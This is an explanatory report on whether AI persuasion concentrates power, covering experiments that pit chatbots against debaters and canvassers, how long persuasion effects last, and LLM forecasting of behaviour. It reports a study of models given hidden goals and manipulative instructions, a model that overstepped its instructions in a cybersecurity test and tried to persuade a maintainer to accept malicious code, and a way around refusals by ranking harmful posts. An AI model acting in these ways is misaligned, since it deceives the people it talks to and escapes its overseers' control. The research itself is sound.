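# AI systems that shape human behaviour better than experts, and who gains power from them

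## What does it mean to gain power by shaping what people do?

AI persuasion means using artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do, most often through text that a program writes for one reader at a time. Persuasion was already a large business before computers could hold a conversation. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) puts the world's advertising spending in 2021 at more than $700 billion, and spending on political advertising before the 2020 US election at more than $14 billion. Until recently, the people who spent that money had to rely on other people to do the talking. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems move opinions further than champion debaters and professional fundraisers do when both work through typed conversation. If that ability is for sale or belongs to a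 handful of companies, it may also move power from some people to others, but showing that the systems are persuasive doesn't show that this will happen.

### Who is involved, and how the machine gets its behaviour

A *supplier* is an organisation, such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that trains or operates an AI system and decides how it behaves. A *campaigner* is anyone who uses an AI system to influence other people, such as a political party, a firm, a charity or a government. The *audience* is the people whose beliefs or behaviour the campaigner targets. When a charity rents a chatbot to ask for donations, the charity is the campaigner and the company renting it out is the supplier. One organisation can be both. A government, for example, might build its own model and use it on its citizens.

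An AI model can influence what people do even when nobody is running a campaign to persuade them. In October 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen told Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that he had found almost every hotel and meal on a trip through France and Spain by asking GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*). The model's answers had a good deal of influence on where Cowen spent his money, though nobody had targeted him.

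Chatbots of this kind run on language models, which acquire their behaviour in stages. The supplier first trains the model to predict the next word in a vast body of text, after which it can write in almost any voice and for almost any cause. The supplier then trains it further on examples and ratings of good answers. This stage, called *post-training*, produces most of the model's manners, refusals and habitual opinions. Finally, whoever deploys the model can add a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that users normally do not see. These might tell the model to answer questions about a charity and encourage the reader to give. A campaigner usually controls only the system prompt, unless the model is *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter its files.

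### Power

The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and "commanding" all drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but claiming power over them would seem mad, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who waves the same drivers off to the left does have power over them, because most of them meant to go straight on.

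Dahl turned this into arithmetic. Let p₁ be the probability that B does something if A acts, and p₂ the probability that B does it if A does not act. The amount of A's power, M, is then

M = p₁ − p₂

Suppose a student has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and the chance stays the same after the professor politely suggests it. The suggestion gives the professor no power over whether the student reads the book. If a threat to fail the student raises the chance to 99%, the professor's power in this matter is 0.98, the difference between the two probabilities.

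Comparing the power of two actors is harder. Dahl could get each of ten students to turn up for a Friday exam, while the New Haven police could keep about half the drivers near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He thought it was impossible to say who had more power, because no natural scale combines the size of the change with the number of people and the kind of behaviour. The same problem arises when comparing a campaigner who strongly influences a few thousand voters with a supplier whose product very slightly influences hundreds of millions of users.

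Dahl looked for power where people openly want different things and one side prevails. Later critics pointed out that the powerful can also prevent an open contest by keeping a grievance off the agenda. The social theorist Steven Lukes went further in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), and his later summary (Lukes 2012) describes power that averts conflict by getting people to want what the powerful want them to want. A chatbot that argues a voter out of supporting a tax exercises power as Dahl understood it. A chatbot that shapes what its users think worth wanting over years of daily use would exercise the kind of power Lukes described, and could do so without anyone noticing a dispute.

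Lukes himself raises a well-known difficulty with this idea, which is how an observer can tell real agreement from agreement that power has produced when everyone seems content. He notes that the anthropologist James Scott held that dominated people mostly feign their consent. The blog post *Lukes on power* (2010), from Understanding Society, objects that Lukes explains very little about how anyone comes to shape what others want. AI is unusually convenient to study on both counts because it is a definite means of influence, and a researcher can randomly assign some people to talk to a chatbot and compare what they want with what the others want, which nobody could ever do with an ideology. Such a test can show that the conversation changed a belief, but not that the change went against the person's interests, which is the part of the theory Lukes calls most contested.

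*Concentration of power* means that a few actors hold a growing share of control over collective decisions while the checks on them weaken. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the most extreme case, in which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. 80,000 Hours lists AI persuasion campaigns and subtly biased AI advisers among the possible contributors. It considers such interference with what people know the least studied part of the problem, and thinks it would probably not be enough on its own.

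### Persuasion, manipulation and prediction

A fitness coach who explains the proven health benefits of exercise is persuading the client, while a coach who shames the client about their body is manipulating them. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives this example and adds that one coach may well do both at once. The paper uses "persuasion" for the whole range, including manipulation. A narrower meaning is more helpful for asking who gains power, and Felix Simon (2026) uses it in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. In this narrower sense, *persuasion* changes beliefs or actions by giving people reasons or information that they can inspect and reject, whereas *manipulation* does so by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses.

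The border between persuasion and manipulation is disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), some philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, others as trickery or as pressure, and some doubt that any definition will work. An influential proposal defines it as hidden influence, which fits deception well but not nagging or guilt trips, which are usually obvious to the victim. Both persuasion and manipulation can confer power, as the philosopher Robert Noggle points out in *Manipulation in politics* (2021). The distinction matters for measurement because researchers can establish how much a conversation influenced someone much more easily than whether it did so fairly.

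*Behavioural prediction* is estimating what a person or group will do, or how they will respond to a message or offer. A gym that works out from its entry records which members will cancel by March is predicting behaviour. Like Dahl's man on the street corner, who knows that the drivers will keep right, the gym has not yet changed what anyone does. It gains some power once it acts on the forecast, say by offering a discount to the members it expects to lose.

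### How to read a persuasion experiment

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from experiments with a common design, and the first study by Hackenburg and colleagues is a good example. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, typically six exchanges over 14 minutes. Afterwards, they rated the policy again. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something harmless and non-political.

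Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in politics, age, stubbornness and everything else, so any later difference between them must come from the conversation or from chance. The comparison group is needed because ratings drift a little by themselves. If the people who met a persuader end at an average of 58 and the comparison group at 50, the *persuasive effect* is 8 percentage points. Researchers measure the effect on actions the same way. If 30% of the people who met a persuader sign a petition and 20% of the comparison group do, the effect is 10 points. This is Dahl's p₁ − p₂, with a group of people in place of the single student.

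Every estimate has a margin of error. Hackenburg and colleagues hired ordinary online workers as persuaders, and these workers moved opinion by 4.7 points. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, was 3.3 to 6.1. Some researchers report effects in standard deviations instead of points. The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread, and dividing an effect by it lets readers compare studies that used different scales. If the standard deviation is 25 points, a 10-point effect is 0.4 standard deviations.

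An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot, but it does not mean that one person in ten changed sides. Someone who goes from 20 to 30 is still opposed. Simon compares such a shift to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine. People may also say what they think the researchers want to hear. Asking them again months later partly checks for this, since the wish to please a researcher is unlikely to last that long.

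### Where the worry came from

Fear of mass manipulation is older than computers. In 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that Michael Phillips replied in 1997 with a large body of evidence that some advertising does manipulate people, but that its critics vastly overestimate its power. People now disagree in the same way about how powerfully AI can manipulate.

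Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) shifted attention from advertisements to data. It defines surveillance capitalism as an economic order that takes human experience as raw material for prediction and sale, and associates it with unprecedented concentrations of wealth, knowledge and power. In a Harvard Gazette interview, *High tech is watching you* (2019), Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, said that technology companies collect more data than their services need and sell forecasts of behaviour to advertisers. She said that competition for better forecasts then pushes companies to use cues and rewards to steer people towards profitable outcomes. She gave no figure in the interview for how much the cues change behaviour.

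Language models made it possible to shape what people do through conversation as well. In 2023, Burtell and Woodside at Yale expected persuasive power to shift towards whoever had AI expertise, money and personal data. If governments barred companies from persuasive AI, the advantage might pass to states and criminals. In an October 2023 post, reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, Altman predicted that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence.

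By 2025 Altman had a different fear. In the conversation with Cowen, he worried that a single model that talks to the whole world and learns from it might subtly convince everyone of something without anyone intending it. Cowen replied that, as a professor, he finds people pretty hard to persuade. Altman's scenario would count as influence on Dahl's measure, which does not depend on intent, though it is hard to name anyone who would gain from it.

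### The argument in five premises

The case that AI persuasion will concentrate power can be put as follows.

1. AI systems are better than human experts at changing minds.
2. They predict well how people will respond.
3. The advantage holds outside experiments.
4. Control over it is unequal.
5. Others cannot counter it.

If all five are true, those who control the best systems gain power over everyone else.

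Beating experts matters because rich campaigners can already hire experts. A system only as good as a hired canvasser would save a party money and let it hold many more conversations. A better system gives its owner an ability that hiring people could not. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that large campaigners could then replace their professional persuaders in text campaigns, rather than just assist them.

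A campaigner with good predictions knows whom to approach, when, and with what, and can skip the people who won't respond. The overall argument probably depends less on this premise than on any other, because if the same arguments work about equally well on everybody, the campaigner hardly needs to tell people apart. Prediction would still help anyone who influences people through prices, offers or timing.

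Persuading people is much harder in ordinary life than in an experiment, where they are paid for their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues concede that a 14-minute exchange is difficult to reproduce outside the experiment, that platforms may keep persuasive systems out, and that how many people a message reaches tends to vary far more than how persuasive it is. Simon considers persuasiveness the easy part and getting attention the main constraint. In Dahl's terms, a chatbot has no power over people who never use it, however persuasive it is, because p₁ and p₂ are equal for them.

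If control were equal, rival campaigns with equally good systems might largely cancel each other out. Hackenburg and colleagues observe that cheap, widely available persuasion could even spread power by helping small charities and grassroots groups against richer opponents. They also describe two ways it could concentrate power. The actors with the most money may get the best systems, or the suppliers may gain even when every campaigner has the same access, because suppliers decide which positions their models will argue for.

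The last premise separates concentrated power from an ordinary political advantage. Parties have often led in some campaign technique for an election or two before their opponents copied it. Rival campaigns, journalists, courts, regulators and people's own AI advisers might likewise counter an AI campaign. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts it has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Experiments on single conversations can hardly settle whether those means would fail, since correction works across whole societies and over years.

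## Do AI systems persuade people better than human experts do?

Right after a typed conversation, AI systems are much more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, but several months later their lead is small. The lead is also new. Hackenburg and colleagues recount that early AI systems were on average no more persuasive than people, and that in 2021 a purpose-built debating machine still fell short of professional debaters. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) summarises a 2025 meta-analysis that pooled seven studies from 2023 to 2025 and found AI systems and people about equally persuasive. Results varied widely, mostly with the model, the topic, and whether the AI system held a conversation or wrote a single message.

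*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) gave an early sign that AI can persuade better than people. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers to two-choice questions while a chat partner argued for one of the answers, sometimes the wrong one. Human partners also earned money when they persuaded the quiz taker. Quiz takers chose the answer their partner argued for 67.5% of the time when the partner was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, and 59.9% of the time when the partner was human. The gap was about 10 points for wrong answers and 3.5 for right ones. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no clear lead over human partners overall.

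Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz, starting at about 13 points and falling by roughly a point with each question, while the human partners were as persuasive at the end as at the start. These partners were ordinary online workers, so the quiz could not show how an AI system would do against people who persuade for a living or for sport.

### The contest with experts

Hackenburg and colleagues ran their four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and an audience of 6,923 people. Three of the experiments measured opinions on ten British policy questions, and the fourth measured donations to charity. The AI persuaders were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In the opinion experiments, the researchers used system prompts to instruct the models to argue with facts and evidence, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research.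 Nobody told the audience whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

The researchers sought out strong human opponents. They held a three-week tournament in which 1,154 online workers competed to change minds, and invited the best 87 to face the AI systems. They also recruited 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters voted on which positions to argue and could be paid to research them in advance. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

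| Persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the best tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, about £8 per conversation for results | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | Issues 7 days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
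| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, about £8.50 per conversation for results | Issues 3 weeks ahead, about 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of live practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points, and the debaters moved it a little under two-thirds as much. Perhaps surprisingly, the canvassers did no better than the tournament winners, who were amateurs. The canvassers' long practice in fundraising may not carry over well to arguing about policy in writing.

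The human average could hide a few gifted persuaders, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for every persuader in the first two experiments. The best individual's estimate was 9.9 points, four points below the AI average in those experiments. Most persuaders held fewer than twenty conversations each, so the statistical model pulls individual estimates towards the group average, which makes outliers harder to see. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI average, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance. The data provide no evidence that any individual is more persuasive than the AI systems, though they can't rule it out.

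AI's lead ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across the ten policy questions. It was larger among people who were initially less favourable to the position and among those who knew less about the issue. Of the people who began opposed to a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

### Coaching the humans, slowing the machines

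Chess and Go players improved by studying programs that could beat them, and persuaders might improve the same way. Hackenburg and colleagues invited the debaters back, and 43 came. Over two four-hour sessions, they practised against the AI system, read its instructions, and reviewed their own earlier conversations, each marked with how far it had shifted the other person's view. At any point in a transcript, they could see what the AI system would have written in their place.

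The debaters changed how they argued. Their messages grew by 19%, and they made about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation, a rise of 54%. Their results barely changed. They moved opinion by 9.7 points, the best result of any human group, but the gain over their earlier performance was only about one point and could have been chance. Measured against the AI systems in the same experiment, their deficit shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 4.6 in the table comes from pooling the AI results of three experiments.)

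Slowing the AI systems down and shortening their replies had a much larger effect. Before coaching, a debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while an AI system produced 294 words in under a second. For some conversations, the researchers made the AI systems wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep to about 55 words. The AI systems' lead over the coached debaters then disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

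This is probably the most informative result in the study, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the slowed or the full-speed version. At human speed and length, the AI systems were about as good as well-prepared champion debaters. The rest of their advantage came from how much they could write in the time available.

### From speed to claims to opinions

Hackenburg and colleagues explain the effect of speed by noting that a system that writes faster can fit more text, and therefore more factual claims, into a conversation. Full-speed AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and slowed ones made about 12. More claims went with larger shifts in opinion. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in the size of those shifts.

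Other evidence supports this. When the researchers slowed the AI systems, the audience's ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how well the partner understood them and how much they enjoyed the talk fell only about half as much. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, so padding does not seem to explain the result.

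The last step is less certain than the others. The experiment randomly varied speed and length together, and the number of claims changed with them, so nobody has isolated the effect of claims. The slowed AI systems also did no better than the coached debaters, even though they made about 12 claims per conversation and the debaters' 54% rise implies that they made between four and five. Either a debater's claim was more persuasive than an AI system's, or the debaters had other strengths that made up the difference.

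It's also unclear why making more claims would be more persuasive. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims. Hackenburg and colleagues say they cannot separate these explanations with their data. The answer affects whether AI persuasion leaves people better informed, because people learn much from the claims only if they weigh them.

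Their choice of instructions drew on a larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), in which 19 models argued about 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved opinion by 8.3 points. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence raised that to 10.6. Two techniques that campaigners regard highly did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and the exchange of personal experiences.

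The *Levers* study also found that talking to a model shifted people's views 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. That may help explain why the older studies, many of which used single messages, found AI systems and humans so similar in persuasiveness.

Bigger models were more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times as much computing power in training would add about 1.6 points. But two releases of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size, with different post-training, were 3.5 points apart. In their own post-training, the researchers trained a second model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would shift opinion most, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised a small open-weight model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o release. Tailoring arguments to the individual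 added less than a point.

### True and false claims

In the *Levers* study, the instructions and training that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the researchers estimated an effect of 15.9 points, with about 30% of the claims inaccurate.

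This may be because a model pushed to produce many claims runs out of good ones. When the researchers told one large model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, which suggests that falsehoods do not work better than facts.

In the contest with experts, accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with similarly large shifts in opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues also asked people whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers were almost unrelated to how much of the partner's writing was false (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). People felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Accuracy varied widely between models, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders.

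So lying doesn't make a campaigner more persuasive, and carelessness with facts doesn't make them less so, at least within a single conversation. The quiz suggests that errors might make a source less persuasive later if people notice them. Liu and colleagues found that quiz takers followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time, instead of 72.6%, after it had argued for a wrong answer and they had stayed confident of the right one. But people seldom know enough to notice errors in a conversation about tax or asylum policy.

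This also makes persuasion harder to distinguish from manipulation. The AI systems gave people reasons they could in principle inspect and reject, but people could not check 37 claims in 14 minutes and mostly could not tell which ones to doubt.

### From opinions to signatures and money

Campaigners usually want to change people's opinions only as a means to winning votes, money or signatures. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI systems ask people in the UK to sign real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to the treatment of pigs. To count as having signed, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the signing rate by 12.8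 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Altogether, 14,779 people took part.

In the petition study, telling a model to provide facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the weakest of eight ways to get signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points. An instruction that let the model mix all the approaches did best, at 23.7 points, followed by asking people to plan when and how they would act, at 21.2. The versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the two effects were not clearly correlated. However, with only 15 versions in one experiment and 8 in the other, a moderate correlation could easily have gone undetected.

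Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI systems were doing two different jobs, because opinions shifted mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. Political scientists call getting supporters to act mobilisation. It may well be more useful to a campaigner than changing opinions, because sympathisers who have not yet acted are easier to move than opponents. The petition study had no human persuaders, so it cannot show whether AI systems mobilise people better than humans do.

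The donation experiment in the expert study does allow that comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues worked with AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and recruited 18 of its canvassers. After each conversation, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence over the comparison group, and Claude Opus 4.6 by about 21 pence. More people gave something after talking to Claude, but most of the difference came from larger gifts.

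Fundraising for this charity was the canvassers' job, so the result is harder to dismiss than a win over debaters on politics. The researchers had instructed Claude to explain concretely what a donation achieves, an approach that had worked in the petition study. They did not test a slowed version of Claude on donations, so it's not known whether speed explains this lead, as it seems to explain the lead on opinions. People rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven ways of encouraging a gift, though Hackenburg and colleagues note that such ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

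### When the model manipulates

In most of these experiments, researchers asked models to argue with information. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested manipulation in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The subjects were public policy, an investment choice involving fictitious funds, and a choice between two fictitious food supplements. Some people talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. Others talked to a model that also had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive. A comparison group read cards that argued for one side.

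The results depended heavily on the subject. Among people whose initial investment choice went against the model's goal, 65% switched after talking to the manipulative model, compared with 35% of those who read the cards. On public policy, the figures were about 49% and 31%. On supplements, the advantage was smaller, and the model that was not told to manipulate did worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's built-in caution about health may have made it less engaging, and the health cards were also unusually effective.

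Instructing the model to use manipulative techniques made little difference to its effectiveness on most measures, although it raised the share of public policy replies containing at least one such technique from 8.8% to 30.3%. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief, while disparaging other groups and sowing doubt about institutions were associated with larger ones. These correlations are tentative, and they rest on an automatic classifier that agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on difficult cases.

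The effects on behaviour were uneven too. After talking to the manipulative model, 62% of people put some of their own bonus into the investment, compared with 52% of those who had read the cards. Willingness to sign a petition rose less, and there was no clear effect on donations or on anything people did about supplements. Akbulut and colleagues compared the model with cards, not with human manipulators, so their results don't show whether AI systems manipulate people better than humans do. The results do suggest that a campaigner gets most of the effect without crude manipulation. If so, a ban on manipulative techniques would leave most of the effect in place.

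### What is left months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted everyone who had taken part in the expert study. For the opinion experiments, 2,782 people answered again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points.

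The researchers found no evidence that the increase in donations lasted. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received another £1 and could again give some of it away. Those who had talked to Claude or to a canvasser did not give detectably more than the comparison group.

Earlier evidence suggested that the effects last longer. In the *Levers* study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. The expert study used different models and issues, but together the two studies suggest that an opinion shift loses more than half its size in the first month and most of the rest within a year. The expert study's follow-up was not part of the original plan, which leaves researchers somewhat more freedom in how they analyse the data, but the remaining 1.9-point shift is hard to attribute to politeness towards the researchers.

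The fading matters less to a campaigner who needs a donation today or a vote on Thursday, because they can time the conversation to suit. A lasting change of opinion would take repeated conversations, and no experiment has yet established whether their effects add up. The quiz gives some reason to doubt that they do, as Claude's lead shrank over ten questions with the same person. Research on single conversations provides little evidence about people who talk to the same chatbot every day for a year.

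### How far the result reaches

Everyone in the audience had signed up for paid online surveys, and people who would never agree to a political chat with a stranger may react differently to one. In the expert study, AI's lead was statistically clear in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined. This suggests that the result holds across differences in age or politics, but it is weaker evidence about people who don't join survey panels. Nationality may matter more, because both the expert study and the petition study took place in Britain, and Akbulut and colleagues found that people in India responded differently from people in the UK and the US on nearly every measure.

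The rules of the chat favoured the AI systems in some ways. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to stop human persuaders from using AI-written text, and they did not let persuaders type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers would reply faster than the debaters could. Since speed explains so much of the AI systems' lead in changing opinions, some of that lead might disappear in an ordinary campaign office. A human with an AI assistant would be faster still, but it would then be hard to separate the human's influence from the AI's.

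Typing also deprives canvassers of much of what they normally rely on, including their voice, manner and standing in the community. In speech, an AI system could not deliver 294 words in a second to a listener. Hackenburg and colleagues note that earlier studies found only a small advantage for video over text in political messages, so a human voice may not help the experts much. But watching a recorded message differs from having a conversation on the doorstep, and nobody has tested AI systems against experts in spoken conversation.

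The persuaders and their audience were also strangers, whereas much everyday persuasion happens between people who know each other. People give more weight to a text from a friend or a doctor than to one from a stranger. Chatbots may gain some of that influence over their regular users, but these experiments did not measure it.

Hackenburg and colleagues note that some experts who did not take part, such as salespeople, negotiators and politicians, might do better. A negotiator can offer concessions and make credible threats, while a politician has a record and a following. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) uses a broader idea of persuasion that includes building relationships and swaying whole publics. It also distinguishes the typical professional from the best human at a particular task, such as Henry Kissinger at diplomacy. The debaters and canvassers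 were not experts of Kissinger's rank, though they were among the best available at roughly the task in the experiments, which was to make a single short argument.

Finally, the stakes were low. Giving away part of a £1 bonus costs almost nothing, and signing a petition leads to little more than some unwanted email. It is unknown whether AI systems also beat experts when people could lose their savings or their reputation, and an experiment to find out would be hard to run ethically. Some evidence may come from accidents instead. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a model that went beyond its instructions in a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026. Among other things, it tried to persuade the human maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code.

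## Can AI systems predict what people will do, and does that help to change it?

AI systems predict fairly well which of several messages will have the largest average effect, but are much worse at predicting what a particular person will do. Knowing the average is often enough for a campaigner, who can send the best message to everybody. Predictions about individuals have added little to persuasion so far, though they may be more useful for deciding whom to contact and when.

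Prediction can mean three different tasks, and a system can be good at one and poor at the others. A clinic might want to know how many more patients would book a vaccination if its letter named their doctor. It might also want to know whether one patient, Mrs Jones, will book, or to find out something she has kept to herself, such as a fear of needles.

### Forecasting the average effect of a message

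For *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (*Nature*, 2026), Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with 119,330 participants in the United States. The original researchers had shown different texts to randomly chosen groups and compared their answers, which gave 469 effects to predict. Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, descriptions of imaginary Americans, each text and the survey questions, and had it estimate how these people would answer. They then compared the simulated answers across texts, as the original researchers had done with real ones.

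The forecasts correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. They stayed accurate for studies that had not been published or posted online before GPT-4's training data ended, so GPT-4 could not simply have memorised the results. GPT-4 also forecast 606 effects from a second collection, made up of 15 megastudies, which are large trials that each test many interventions at once. These forecasts were less accurate than the first set but comparable to the pooled forecasts of experts, which are a demanding standard because pooling cancels out many individual errors.

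An earlier test suggests that this ability appeared suddenly. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, asked 119 experts and two models to forecast the results of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The experts' combined forecasts had a correlation of 0.87 with the actual effects, compared with 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.07 for GPT-3.5, the model a generation older.

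Researchers have tested predictions of survey answers more than predictions of behaviour in ordinary settings, and survey answers may also be easier to predict. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) had a language model predict the outcomes of 276 field experiments, which measure what people do in their usual surroundings. *The AI interviewer*, a review of this research, reports that the model was about 78% accurate and is probably less accurate on complex social issues.

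AI systems can also forecast the behaviour of groups that discuss a decision. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated people who discussed foreign policy as equals or advised a leader. The experiments tested, for example, whether people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of lives lost instead of lives saved. In five of six comparisons, the simulated effects had the same direction as the effects in people.

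GPT-4 was worse at predicting the size of effects than at ranking them. Steve Bickley, an economics researcher at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary on the *Nature* study that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Combining GPT-4's forecasts with human ones gave more accurate predictions than either alone, so GPT-4 and people seem to make somewhat different mistakes.

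### Choosing the best of ten appeals

Forecasts that are double the true effect can still be very useful. Suppose a charity has written ten appeals. The average appeal raises the share of readers who donate by 5 percentage points, and the true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the charity picks an appeal at random, it can expect an effect of 5 points.

If the effects follow a normal distribution, the best of ten will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. A charity that somehow knew all the true effects could therefore expect 5 + 1.54 × 2, or about 8.1 points. A charity with imperfect forecasts will get something in between. If r is the correlation between the forecasts and the true effects, μ the average effect and σ the standard deviation between appeals, the expected effect of the appeal with the highest forecast is

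E = μ + r × 1.54 × σ

With a correlation of 0.8, this comes to about 7.5 points. The charity has gained 2.5 points without showing real people any of the appeals.

Doubling every forecast doesn't change their order, so the charity would pick the same appeal and get the same 7.5 points. The error would matter only if the charity used the forecast to decide whether the campaign was worth its cost, because it would expect 15 points. It can correct this by testing the winning appeal on a modest number of real readers. Zhu and colleagues tried a statistical version of this correction, using a small human sample to estimate how far off the simulation was. Adding the simulated answers sometimes gave a better estimate than the human sample alone, even though the simulated effect was the wrong size.

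The formula also implies that even perfect forecasts add less than 0.8 points if the appeals differ by only half a point. Forecasting therefore helps most when the appeals differ widely, and an AI system can quickly write appeals that do. The *Levers* study of political persuasion applied the same principle within a conversation, using a second model to pick the most promising of a dozen possible replies.

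Using AI to choose messages by their predicted effect may also get around some safeguards. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that a model may refuse to write such posts but still help someone find the most harmful existing ones. To prevent this, suppliers would have to block requests to rank messages as well as requests to write them. But health agencies have good reasons to make the same ranking requests, such as finding the most damaging rumours so they can rebut them.

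### Predicting one person's choices

Before language models came along, social scientists found individual lives hard to predict, even with detailed data. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, 160 teams worked with data on more than 4,000 American families. The data described each child's life from birth to age nine in nearly 13,000 variables, and the teams had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, such as school grades and eviction. The best models explained about a fifth of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about a twentieth in the other four outcomes. They predicted only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables.

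Campaigners usually need to know what someone will do this week, not in six years, and recent language models have been more successful with questions of that kind. *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of using such models to simulate people, describes a project that built 1,052 simulated Americans, each from an interview with a real person. The simulations matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later.

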